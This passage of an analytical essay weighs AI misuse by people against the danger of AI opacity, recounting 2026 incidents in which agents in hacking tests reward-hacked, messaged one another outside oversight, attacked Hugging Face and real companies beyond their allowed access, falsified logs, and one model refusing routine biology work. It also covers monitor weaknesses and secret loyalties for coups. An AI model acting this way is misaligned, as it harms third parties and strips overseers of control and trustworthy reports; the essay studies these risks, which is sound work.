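None of these studies measures how much AI helps people who are already skilled. This is a serious gap, because a trained biologist with a grudge has already overcome the obstacles that stopped most participants in Hong and colleagues' trial. METR says studies of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and researchers have no established procedure to judge new work against. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and AI might do little to help with that.

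### Whether AI helps attackers on computer networks

Computer attacks need no laboratory, so AI can carry out much more of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including companies and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. The attackers had given the model a false account of their purpose. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decisions. Claude sometimes produced false findings, which slowed the attackers down.

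This case is better evidence that AI lowers the cost of attacks than that it gives attackers new powers. A state could already hire skilled hackers, but if AI does 80 to 90 per cent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. The evidence comes from the company that sold the service, and outsiders could not check most of it. It is also evidence of espionage, not mass death. 80,000 Hours thinks cyberattacks alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, and worries more that they could give attackers access to other weapons.

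The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. This shows that an AI system can link many stages of an attack together, which the beginners in the biology trial mostly could not do even with AI's help. The network had no human defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the attacker, so the result does not show that the model could defeat a well-protected company.

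The evidence thus supports the second step of the argument more strongly for computer attacks than for biological ones. This weakens the argument as a whole, because biological attacks could kill far more people.

### Whether people would use the power

Attackers have been rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who founded an organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, as saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who do rarely have the expertise. Amodei fears that AI will give malicious people of average ability the intelligence they lack.

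AI does not have to close the gap completely to raise the risk. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to cause a pandemic and 10,000 could do it, out of 5 billion adults. If ability and malice are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 1,000 × 10,000 / 5 billion, or 0.002. If AI raised the number of capable people to 10 million, the expected number would be 2. The assumption that ability and malice are unrelated is the weak point in this calculation. The long training that a biologist needs may put off people who are impulsive or very disturbed. If so, by making that training less necessary, AI would increase both the number of capable people and the share of them who want to cause harm.

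For now, states are more likely than terrorists to hold the most advanced systems. Their leaders may not want a catastrophe, but they can still cause one by mistake. A SIPRI report cited by 80,000 Hours found that an arms race can become dangerous before anyone deploys the new technology, because a state may react to weapons it only believes its rival has. AI might also help prevent such errors, for instance by distinguishing real missile launches from false alarms like the one Petrov faced.

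### How long a few remain a few

In 2026 AI companies began to withhold their models' strongest hacking capabilities from most customers. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. As long as such restrictions hold, this power is concentrated in the companies, the customers they approve and the governments that can pressure them.

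Restrictions can fail if users trick a model into answering or thieves copy it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from 2025 models despite their safeguards. Companies have since strengthened those safeguards, sometimes so much that they block harmless work. The blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in which several systems were asked a routine question about a technique for testing patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer, citing biosecurity. Open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist gave the best two of their reports 85 per cent, ten points more than the report by the older Claude Opus 5. The test used only one question and one judge, but it illustrates how a refusal by one company may merely send a user elsewhere.

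The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones on general measures of ability. If the same lag holds for dangerous abilities, a capability that a company restricts on 1 January will be available to anyone with the hardware by about 1 May. Four months is enough time for a software company to use the restricted model to find and fix many flaws. But a hospital that updates its computers once a year will still be exposed, and few countries could build new stocks of protective equipment in that time.

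The lag could be longer for a particular skill, since a developer may remove dangerous material from an open-weight model's training data, and the largest models need costly hardware. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, whereas a company that discovers a danger in a closed model can tighten its safeguards the next day. METR makes this point about laboratory trials, which take months and so tend to finish after a model's release.

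Nielsen has not settled on a view of open models. In 2023 he wrote that they may spread power more fairly in the short term, but that in the long term people will have too much power, and sharing it more widely will make matters worse. By June 2025 he was "somewhat reluctantly" in favour of them, partly because outsiders can test them much more thoroughly than closed models. Both opinions are reasonable, because open release makes a system easier to examine but also gives its abilities to everyone, including people who should not have them.

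### Systems that refuse or defend

The machine in the thought experiment obeys every order, but a developer could build one that refuses to help with mass killing, or even one that declines to develop any technology that human institutions could not manage. Understanding such a system would reduce the danger from people, because its makers could check that the refusal was genuine. This is an objection to the fourth step of the argument, which assumes that a well-understood system does whatever its user wants.

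Nielsen replies that one system refusing is not enough. Suppose 20 comparable systems are on the market and each refuses a dangerous request 95 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, an attacker who tries all of them has a 64 per cent chance of finding one that helps. To prevent this, someone would have to make sure that every developer in the world built reliable refusals, which Nielsen thinks might take a frightening amount of surveillance.

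interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement*, a reply to his essay, sees a danger in the refusals themselves. People disagree about values, so it asks with whom a system should be aligned. If the answer is humanity as a whole, the system may conclude that it should hide its discoveries from people, or deceive them so that they do not make the same discoveries themselves. Humans would then be something like its pets. This is a good objection to a superintelligence that manages all of human knowledge for our own good. It has less force against a system with a short list of things it won't do. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell poison to a suspicious customer has not taken over the customer's life.

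AI can also help defenders, so the second step of the argument can be true while the danger shrinks. AI Impacts notes that if AI speeds up thinking in general, it should also speed up the work that protects people. Suppose that without AI there are ten attempted attacks in a decade, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successes is then 0.1. If AI triples the attempts and doubles each one's chance of success, the expected number rises to 0.6. If AI also helps defenders stop nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, it falls to 0.06, below the original 0.1.

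Governments have begun to invest in this possibility. The UK is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up research on vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same article, the research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers, from restricting access to detecting misuse.

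Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the field. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Defenders also have to protect everything, because attackers need only one success. These points favour Nielsen's view in biology, though they are not measurements.

### From "not enough" to "the main danger"

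A further objection is that AI systems might cause a catastrophe without anyone inventing a new weapon or ordering an attack. Suppose people gradually hand control of power stations, farms and transport to AI systems and ordinary robots. If those systems later acted together to cut off food and electricity, billions of people could die.

Nielsen can reply that control over food and electricity is itself destructive power, and his definition includes power that a machine wields. But this reply makes the first step of the argument true by definition, because neither a person nor a machine can cause a catastrophe without the power to cause one. The step then gives no reason to fear people more than machines.

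The record so far gives this argument some support. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported in October 2026 that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, whereas people have started several. This is weak evidence about the future, because until recently no AI system could have attempted such a project, and AI systems have already caused smaller incidents that no human intended.

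The argument's conclusion also goes further than its four premises support. The premises imply that some danger would remain if people understood AI perfectly, but not that it would be the main danger, because they don't cover the dangers that understanding would remove. Suppose AI causes 100 units of expected harm. If 70 come from people who command obedient systems and 30 from faults that nobody could see, perfect understanding leaves most of the harm in place. If the figures are reversed, it prevents most of the harm. The premises are true in both cases, so anyone defending the conclusion also has to show that opacity adds comparatively little danger of its own.

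## The argument that opacity is a danger in itself

People who think that opacity adds a good deal of danger of its own don't need to assume that anyone has bad aims. They argue in four steps:

1. Training can give an AI system aims and habits that nobody chose.
2. The system is opaque, so its developers cannot reliably find these aims and habits before they release it.
3. AI systems now act in the world as agents, which means that they run programs, use websites and carry out long tasks with little supervision.
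4. Therefore an AI system can do serious harm that no human intended.

In early 2025 this argument was mostly theoretical. Since then, AI agents have broken into the computers of several organisations although nobody wanted them to, so there are now real cases to compare the argument with.

### Amodei's essay

Amodei makes the best-known case for this view in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. An ordinary program won't deceive its users unless someone programs it to. A trained model might, because training rewards results regardless of how the model achieves them. For example, if people rate a model on its reports of finished work, it can get good ratings either by doing the work or by writing convincing reports of work it hasn't done, and training may produce either behavior. Amodei worries that a system could acquire an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power in the same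 way.

He adds that opacity hides evidence of how large the danger is. When he wrote the essay, he knew of no solid evidence that models deceived people or sought power in real use. Researchers had shown that models could lie, but mostly after steering their training somewhat artificially. In real use, they had seen behaviour that resembled cheating on a test, which he did not consider dangerous. He thinks solid evidence is missing partly because nobody can "catch the models red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. That leaves theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable, and he sympathises with both groups.

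Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is as likely as not to have a hidden harmful aim. A model with such an aim would pass the usual tests 90 per cent of the time, because it would behave well when watched, and a model without one would always pass. After a pass, the probability of a hidden aim falls only from 50 to 47 per cent (0.45 / 0.95). If the researcher had a scan that missed only 10 per cent of hidden aims and raised no false alarms, a clean result would lower the probability to 9 per cent (0.05 / 0.55). With weak tests, optimists and pessimists can see the same clean results for years without changing their minds. But a clean result never raises the probability, so the lack of evidence is not a sign of danger.

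Amodei describes a race between interpretability and AI's growing power. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027, but he bet that a dependable scan would take five to ten years, arriving between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, people would be using extremely powerful systems for at least three years before they could examine them properly. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

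To shorten the gap, he wants more research, laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on advanced chips to China. He thinks the controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability work. Even a two-year lead would not cover a three-year gap, so his plan also depends on Anthropic's nearer goal of detecting most problems in a model by 2027. He does not want governments to mandate scans yet, because nobody knows what such a law should require.

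Some of the problems he attributes to opacity have nothing to do with catastrophe. Lenders cannot use an opaque model where the law requires them to explain a mortgage decision. Biologists get predictions about proteins without learning much biology from them. Nobody can rely on a model's own reports to tell whether it is sentient, since training may have taught it what to report.

### How training rewards cheating

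There is now direct evidence that training produces habits nobody chose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Before doing so, it questioned in writing whether this was allowed, then dismissed the doubt.

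In another task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent took control of more of its computer than OpenAI had intended, changed the time and received its reward.

Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so each time an agent cheats successfully and nobody notices, the habit grows stronger. Tasks that cannot be solved honestly are the worst case. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 training tasks are impossible by mistake. An agent can earn a reward on those 20 only by cheating, so any reward it earns on them trains the model to cheat. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. When its researchers later searched the written reasoning from a training run, they found that agents had probed their surroundings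 in forbidden ways more and more often as the run went on. That run contributed to the model behind the most serious incident of 2026.

Nobody at OpenAI chose this habit of cheating on tasks, and several people there would have wanted to know about it. But the habit falls well short of a settled desire for power.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a practice program through a specific flaw and retrieve a piece of secret text. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

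About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

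Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, tried to find out why. The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that many of them could not solve. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs are impossible to break using the prescribed flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

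*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, recounts that within four hours the agents had found a general way to work out the secret text. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the text, and the attack did not improve their scores.

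The evidence about motive comes from the agents' chains of thought, which may not reflect everything that drove them. METR had another AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 for solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 for passwords or shared equipment that might be useful later. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully. The last figure is still interesting because theorists have long predicted that AI systems would seek resources that help with almost any aim.

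Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined the attack. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which it did.

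This supports the conclusion that AI systems can do harm that no human intended, with two reservations. The harm was theft from a single company, far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI had also told the agents to hack something, with some safeguards off, so the case is weak evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary office task would do the same. OpenAI and one of the investigators both call the incident a "warning shot", and the investigator adds in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last one we get.

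### What nobody could read and what nobody did read

An AI system can do something unexpected either because no method exists that would have revealed the danger or because nobody opened the file that contained the information. Amodei's argument concerns the first case. Better interpretability would help there, but it would not help a company that doesn't open its files.

OpenAI mostly did not read its agents' written reasoning, in which, OpenAI reports, they were "highly explicit" about trying to deceive the scorer. The company already had automatic monitors that search such reasoning for signs of trouble, and used them on much of its other work, but it did not run them on these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved those monitors after it knew what to look for, so the estimate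 probably overstates what it could have done in July. METR did not check the estimate because its investigation did not cover how well safeguards worked.

Some people at OpenAI saw signs of the problem. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving one another messages. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity brought down a shared service, which OpenAI repaired before resuming the tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the repair did not understand what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as several warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. No advance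 in interpretability would have helped the people who saw the June alarm and let the run continue.

Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the attack without anyone reading the agents' reasoning or inspecting their internals. The agents met and reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had given all of them for installing software, and which it has since removed from these test environments. Inspecting the model's internals before the tests might also have revealed a tendency to cheat, but OpenAI already had evidence of it that was easier to obtain. Its researchers found that evidence in the reasoning from training as soon as they searched.

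Even so, there can be too much plain English for anyone to read in practice. METR had about 1,300 records, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average were 2 million tokens and a token were three-quarters of a word, the records would contain about 2 billion words. A person who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them. On Schliesser's definition, a record that nobody can survey before a decision is due counts as opaque, even if each sentence is clear.

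METR therefore had to give most of the reading to other AI agents, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing over six days. These agents missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two sets of records in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records they were reading. They were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that they lied. A monitor that reads chains of thought has the same weakness. People can trust its summary only as far as they trust the monitor, whose weights are as opaque as those of the system it watches.

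Written records protect people only while the system they describe cannot rewrite them. METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 7 per cent of the records, all in small and obvious trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

We can learn least from the records about why the agents carried on after writing that they should not. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outsiders should be able to find out after such an event, including whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would remove the cause. Finding this out could take weeks or months. OpenAI plans to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible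 and to train them to distrust instructions from strangers. If agents trained this way no longer write about cheating, they might have lost the tendency or only stopped putting it into words, and their written reasoning would look the same either way. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. That seems unfair about the security failures, which were prosaic, but right about the tendency to cheat, because people could learn things about it from the model's internals that they cannot learn from its words.

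### Anthropic's three incidents

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had been responsible. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed.

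In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of text in an imaginary company's network. Anthropic had told it that the setting was a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests, the internet was open. Three models reacted in different ways when they came across real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the imaginary target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually wrote that the system was real, and it carried on.
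- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and the package ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- A model that Anthropic used only for research scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the company was real, it stopped.

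Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and it found no model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published. But its judgment mostly fits the categories of Shah and colleagues, who count it as an accident when a system pursues the aim people gave it but lacks a crucial fact. The runs with Opus 4.7 fit less well, because by the end that model had written down the crucial fact and still attacked.

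Blocking internet access would have prevented all three breaches. Anthropic also thinks that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had stated which systems were part of the test. Reading the records would not have stopped the first breach, but it could have prevented the later ones. The incidents went unnoticed for up to three months, but Anthropic had identified all of them by the day after it started looking. Inspecting the models' internals would have added little here, because the models were mostly mistaken about where they were and wrote those mistakes down.

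These runs also show how easily a small sample can miss rare behaviour. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, someone who watched 1,000 of them would have had a 4 per cent chance of seeing a breach, and would have needed to watch about 70,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. Developers can search that many records after the fact, but they cannot easily devise 70,000 realistic situations before a release. This is one reason people hope to find a rare tendency inside a model without waiting for the situation that triggers it.

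Both companies' incidents bear on Amodei's claim about missing evidence. He wrote in 2025 that "smoking gun" evidence would most likely come from interpretability, and he doubted that companies would slow down without such evidence. The evidence came instead from what the agents wrote, and OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models. Cheating on tests had seemed harmless to Amodei, but it became harmful when the models that cheated could break into other people's computers.

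### Whether opacity is only a risk factor

One objection is that, even if all of this is true, the danger is the bad aim or habit itself, and opacity only makes it harder to find.

In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) treat risk as the product of hazard (whatever makes the system itself dangerous), exposure (the setting in which people use it and how far its effects could reach) and vulnerability (how badly prepared people are to avoid or limit the harm). They focus on three hazards: a tendency to act like an agent, long-range planning and an understanding of how to influence the world. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as having little or none of these. But AlphaFold is a neural network, so its workings are also hard to follow. Opacity therefore isn't a hazard in their sense. It fits better under vulnerability, since people cannot prepare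 for a flaw they cannot see. They do say that dangerous behaviour is a more acute problem in systems whose outputs people cannot interpret.

Calling something a risk factor does not make it unimportant, however. A locked fire exit has never started a fire, but people die because of it. Let h be the probability that a new model has a dangerous aim, m the probability that its developers miss that aim, and d the probability that a missed aim leads to disaster. The risk from the model is

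h · m · d

If h is 10 per cent, m is 50 per cent and d is 2 per cent, the risk is 0.1 per cent. Halving either h or m halves the risk, and if either is zero, there is no risk. The formula therefore gives no reason to treat the hazard as the real cause and opacity as a detail.

Opacity can also create the hazard. The agent that copied the hidden software received its reward because nobody noticed how it got its answer, and that reward made the next agent more likely to cheat. A higher m during training therefore leads to a higher h by the end.

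The objection is also right that the danger from opacity depends on which kind of AI people build. Matteucci and colleagues argue that people could get most of the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and better diagnosis, from systems that don't act like agents or make long plans. If developers built only those, h would be very small and opacity would hardly matter for catastrophe. But Matteucci and colleagues admit that companies and armies have strong incentives to build the other kind. The choice is still open, although at present people are choosing to build agents.

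### A system people can read but cannot stop

Suppose everyone could read every step of an AI system's plan to take over the world's computer networks, but nobody could stop it. The system would be perfectly transparent and still disastrous, so the danger would seem to lie in its power, as Nielsen maintains.

Speed alone could cause this. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would be too late for an attack that takes ten minutes. On 11 July, hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face within hours of one agent's discovery, and faster systems would leave less time. Rivalry could cause it too, if a company read of a danger in its own model but released the model anyway for fear of a competitor.

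Speed doesn't prevent an inspection before release, because the system is not yet running. Rivalry is a harder problem, since even Amodei thought that truly compelling evidence of danger would make a slowdown only "just barely possible". The thought experiment therefore shows that understanding a system is not enough to make it safe. It doesn't show that opacity adds no danger, because it describes the one situation in which knowledge is useless by definition.

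Opacity adds the most danger when people could stop a system as soon as they knew what it was doing, because their ignorance may then be the only thing that keeps them from stopping it. If nobody can stop the system, being able to read it makes no difference. In the incidents of 2026, people could still step in once they knew. OpenAI began to shut down its tests shortly after it looked into the alarm of 19 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious record.

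### Whether tests protect better than reading internals

People who accept that opacity is dangerous may still doubt that interpretability is the remedy. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that years of effort to explain models from their smallest parts upward had produced little of use. Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued that year that interpretability would not reliably detect deceptive AI and should be one layer of defence among several.

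The incidents so far support the critics. OpenAI built a test that measures, from behaviour alone, how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when a model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions before the first carries them out would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. But OpenAI designed the test after the attack, when it already knew what to test for.

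Amodei replies that behaviour is the wrong place to look for deception, because a deceptive system behaves well when it matters. He wants interpretability to be an independent check, like an exam whose questions the student has never seen, so he warns developers against training a model on the results. Suppose a scan recognises one internal pattern that goes with lying, and developers penalise the model whenever that pattern appears. Training will then favour models without the pattern. Some of them will be honest, but others will lie in ways the scan doesn't recognise, so developers will learn very little from a clean scan.

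The same reasoning applies to the written records that proved so useful in 2026. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. METR suspects that this may be why the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read that too. If a developer began to punish suspicious reasoning, its models might learn to keep it out of the text. People can read what these agents were doing because companies have avoided a tempting form of training, and nobody can be sure that every company will continue to avoid it.

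Even a weak scan of a model's internals could be worth having. Suppose that tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and monitors of written reasoning also miss 20 per cent. If they fail for unrelated reasons, only 4 per cent get past both, and a scan that catches half of those reduces the figure to 2 per cent. But a model that recognises when it is being watched might deceive both the tests and the monitors. In the extreme case, they miss exactly the same models, so 20 per cent get past both and the scan reduces this to 10 per cent. The same scan then catches five times as many dangerous models as it did when the other checks failed independently. This assumes that the scan fails for different reasons from the other checks, which nobody has shown for a system that tries to hide.

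Nanda and Amodei are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest, since Amodei writes in a footnote to his essay that he does not regard interpretability as the only tool for reducing risk. They disagree about whether interpretability will ever be reliable enough for a developer to certify a model as safe based on it.

### When nobody means harm

The attack on Hugging Face shows that an AI system can do damage without a malicious person wanting it to. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, and the agents gained nothing from it that any human was after. Several people were careless, but they did not intend the attack, and people would still be careless in a world without terrorists or tyrants.

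It is harder to say how much of the damage came from opacity in the strict sense, meaning what remains hidden after people have read everything available. Opacity of this kind causes harm only if a system has a dangerous tendency, the tendency leaves no clear trace in what the system writes or how it behaves under test, and people could have stopped the system if they had known. In the incidents of 2026, the systems had dangerous tendencies and people could have stopped them, but the tendencies left many traces.

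Some laboratory systems leave fewer traces. One is Anthropic's code-sabotaging model, whose output could look unremarkable, though it harmed nobody. The agents that did harm people's systems wrote down what they were doing. Opacity adds danger of its own when a single system both does harm and leaves fewer traces, and nothing known about training rules that out. The companies' written records would be least useful as a warning in that case.

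## How opacity and concentrated power affect each other

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted the companies' agents to break into other people's computers in 2026. But some people may want an AI system to have a hidden purpose, and they are more likely to get away with it if nobody can understand how the system works. Opacity also helps outsiders who want to misuse a model, because its developers cannot be sure that their safeguards work. But understanding a system can also make its owner more powerful, so making AI easier to understand does not always make it safer.

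### Three ways AI could help a coup

In a coup, a small group seizes control of a state. There were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could remove this protection. They have in mind systems far beyond today's, which would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They describe three risk factors:

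- *Singular loyalty* means that AI systems openly obey one leader or a small group. For this to enable a coup, the systems must be good enough to replace soldiers or officials, the state must deploy them widely, and their training must put the leader's orders above the law or leave the conflict between them unresolved.
- *Secret loyalty* means that a system appears to serve an institution but covertly serves one person or group. Someone must be able to influence how developers build the system, inspectors must miss the loyalty, and a powerful institution must then rely on the system.
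- *Exclusive access* means that a few people control capabilities that nobody else has. They need a large lead and enough freedom from supervision to use it. The state does not have to deploy any AI of its own.

A lead in time could become a very large lead in ability. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at the recent pace, in the first four months after AI completely takes over AI research. About three years separated the language model GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

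A plotter might not need to control a whole army either. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) carried out by 60 soldiers and a 1981 coup in Ghana carried out by 10. Groups this small can succeed if no one else intervenes.

Only secret loyalty depends directly on opacity. If the army's robots put the president's orders above the law, everyone may know it and still be unable to stop it. Exclusive access depends more on ordinary secrecy, as when a company does not reveal what its internal models can do. The report describes what a coup of this kind would require, and its scenarios are invented, so it does not estimate how likely one is or how many leaders would want to seize power.

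### Why a secret loyalty is hard to find

Suppose an official wants an army's drones to obey him instead of their commanders. In ordinary software, someone would have to write a rule for this, and a careful reviewer could find it. In a neural network, the same behavior would come from the combined effect of billions of weights, none of which represents the official on its own.

As Davidson and colleagues point out, a secret loyalty resembles the hidden aims that researchers fear training could produce by accident. In both cases the system behaves well whenever bad behavior might expose it, so inspectors face much the same problem, and a method that finds accidental aims should help to find deliberately planted ones. Someone who fears only powerful people therefore still has a reason to support interpretability research. But a secret loyalty, unlike an accidental aim, has a person behind it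 who can study the inspectors' methods and try to defeat them.

If a company uses AI systems to build their successors, a disloyal system could also pass its loyalty on to later generations. An army that inspected only the finished product might be doing so several generations after the loyalty was introduced.

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work and the deception that researchers could then train into models was basic and easy to discover. They expect both obstacles to shrink as AI does more of the work, although detection should improve too. Several teams found a flaw that their colleagues had planted in one of Anthropic's models.

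Inspectors can also look for evidence outside the model. Giving a system a secret loyalty might require unusual training data, which anyone allowed to see it would easily recognise. Suppose inspectors miss a planted loyalty 10 per cent of the time when they have both the finished system and its training data, but 70 per cent of the time when the developer withholds the data. A law that gave inspectors the data would then remove most of this danger without any advance in interpretability. Reading the model matters most when inspectors have all the other evidence and still cannot tell whether it has a secret loyalty.

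### The changes to Grok's instructions

No case of a secret loyalty in a widely used AI system has been publicly confirmed. The closest documented events involve a much cruder method. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa.

xAI blamed a change to Grok's system prompt, the written instructions that a chatbot receives before it reads a user's message. According to the statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide*, somebody made the change without authorisation at about 3.15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May. It directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted that the person had got around its review process for such changes, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue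 Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, and promised more checks. The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes.

xAI did not disclose who had made the May change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Nobody outside the company can therefore say whose interests the change served, or whether the company's account is complete. If the account is right, one employee could alter what a popular chatbot told the public, despite a process meant to prevent it.

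Users noticed almost at once because Grok raised the subject in answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that affected only answers about South African politics might have lasted much longer. xAI then published Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could read its instructions, but they still could not see what it had learned in training.

Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. When The Decoder reported this, xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible, and outsiders could not tell from the answer alone whether it came from an instruction or from training. Asking Grok would not have settled the matter. It did tell users that it had been instructed to accept the "white genocide" story as real, but chatbots sometimes make up such accounts.

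### People who refuse orders

In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order. Davidson and colleagues cite this episode, known as the Saturday Night Massacre, as an example of how officials restrain a leader. The refusals did not save the prosecutor's job, but they alerted the public, and Nixon resigned the following August.

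Refusal is a useful check partly because people differ. Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 commanders, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. Now suppose 20 copies of one AI model replace the commanders, and the model has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all 20 obey is about 80 per cent.

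Designers could also make the machines a better check on a coup than the people they replace. If the model had only a 0.1 per cent chance of obeying, the coup would be less likely to succeed than with human commanders. Automation replaces many people's separate consciences with one set of rules for the model, so the protection depends on who writes those rules and whether anyone can confirm that the model follows them.

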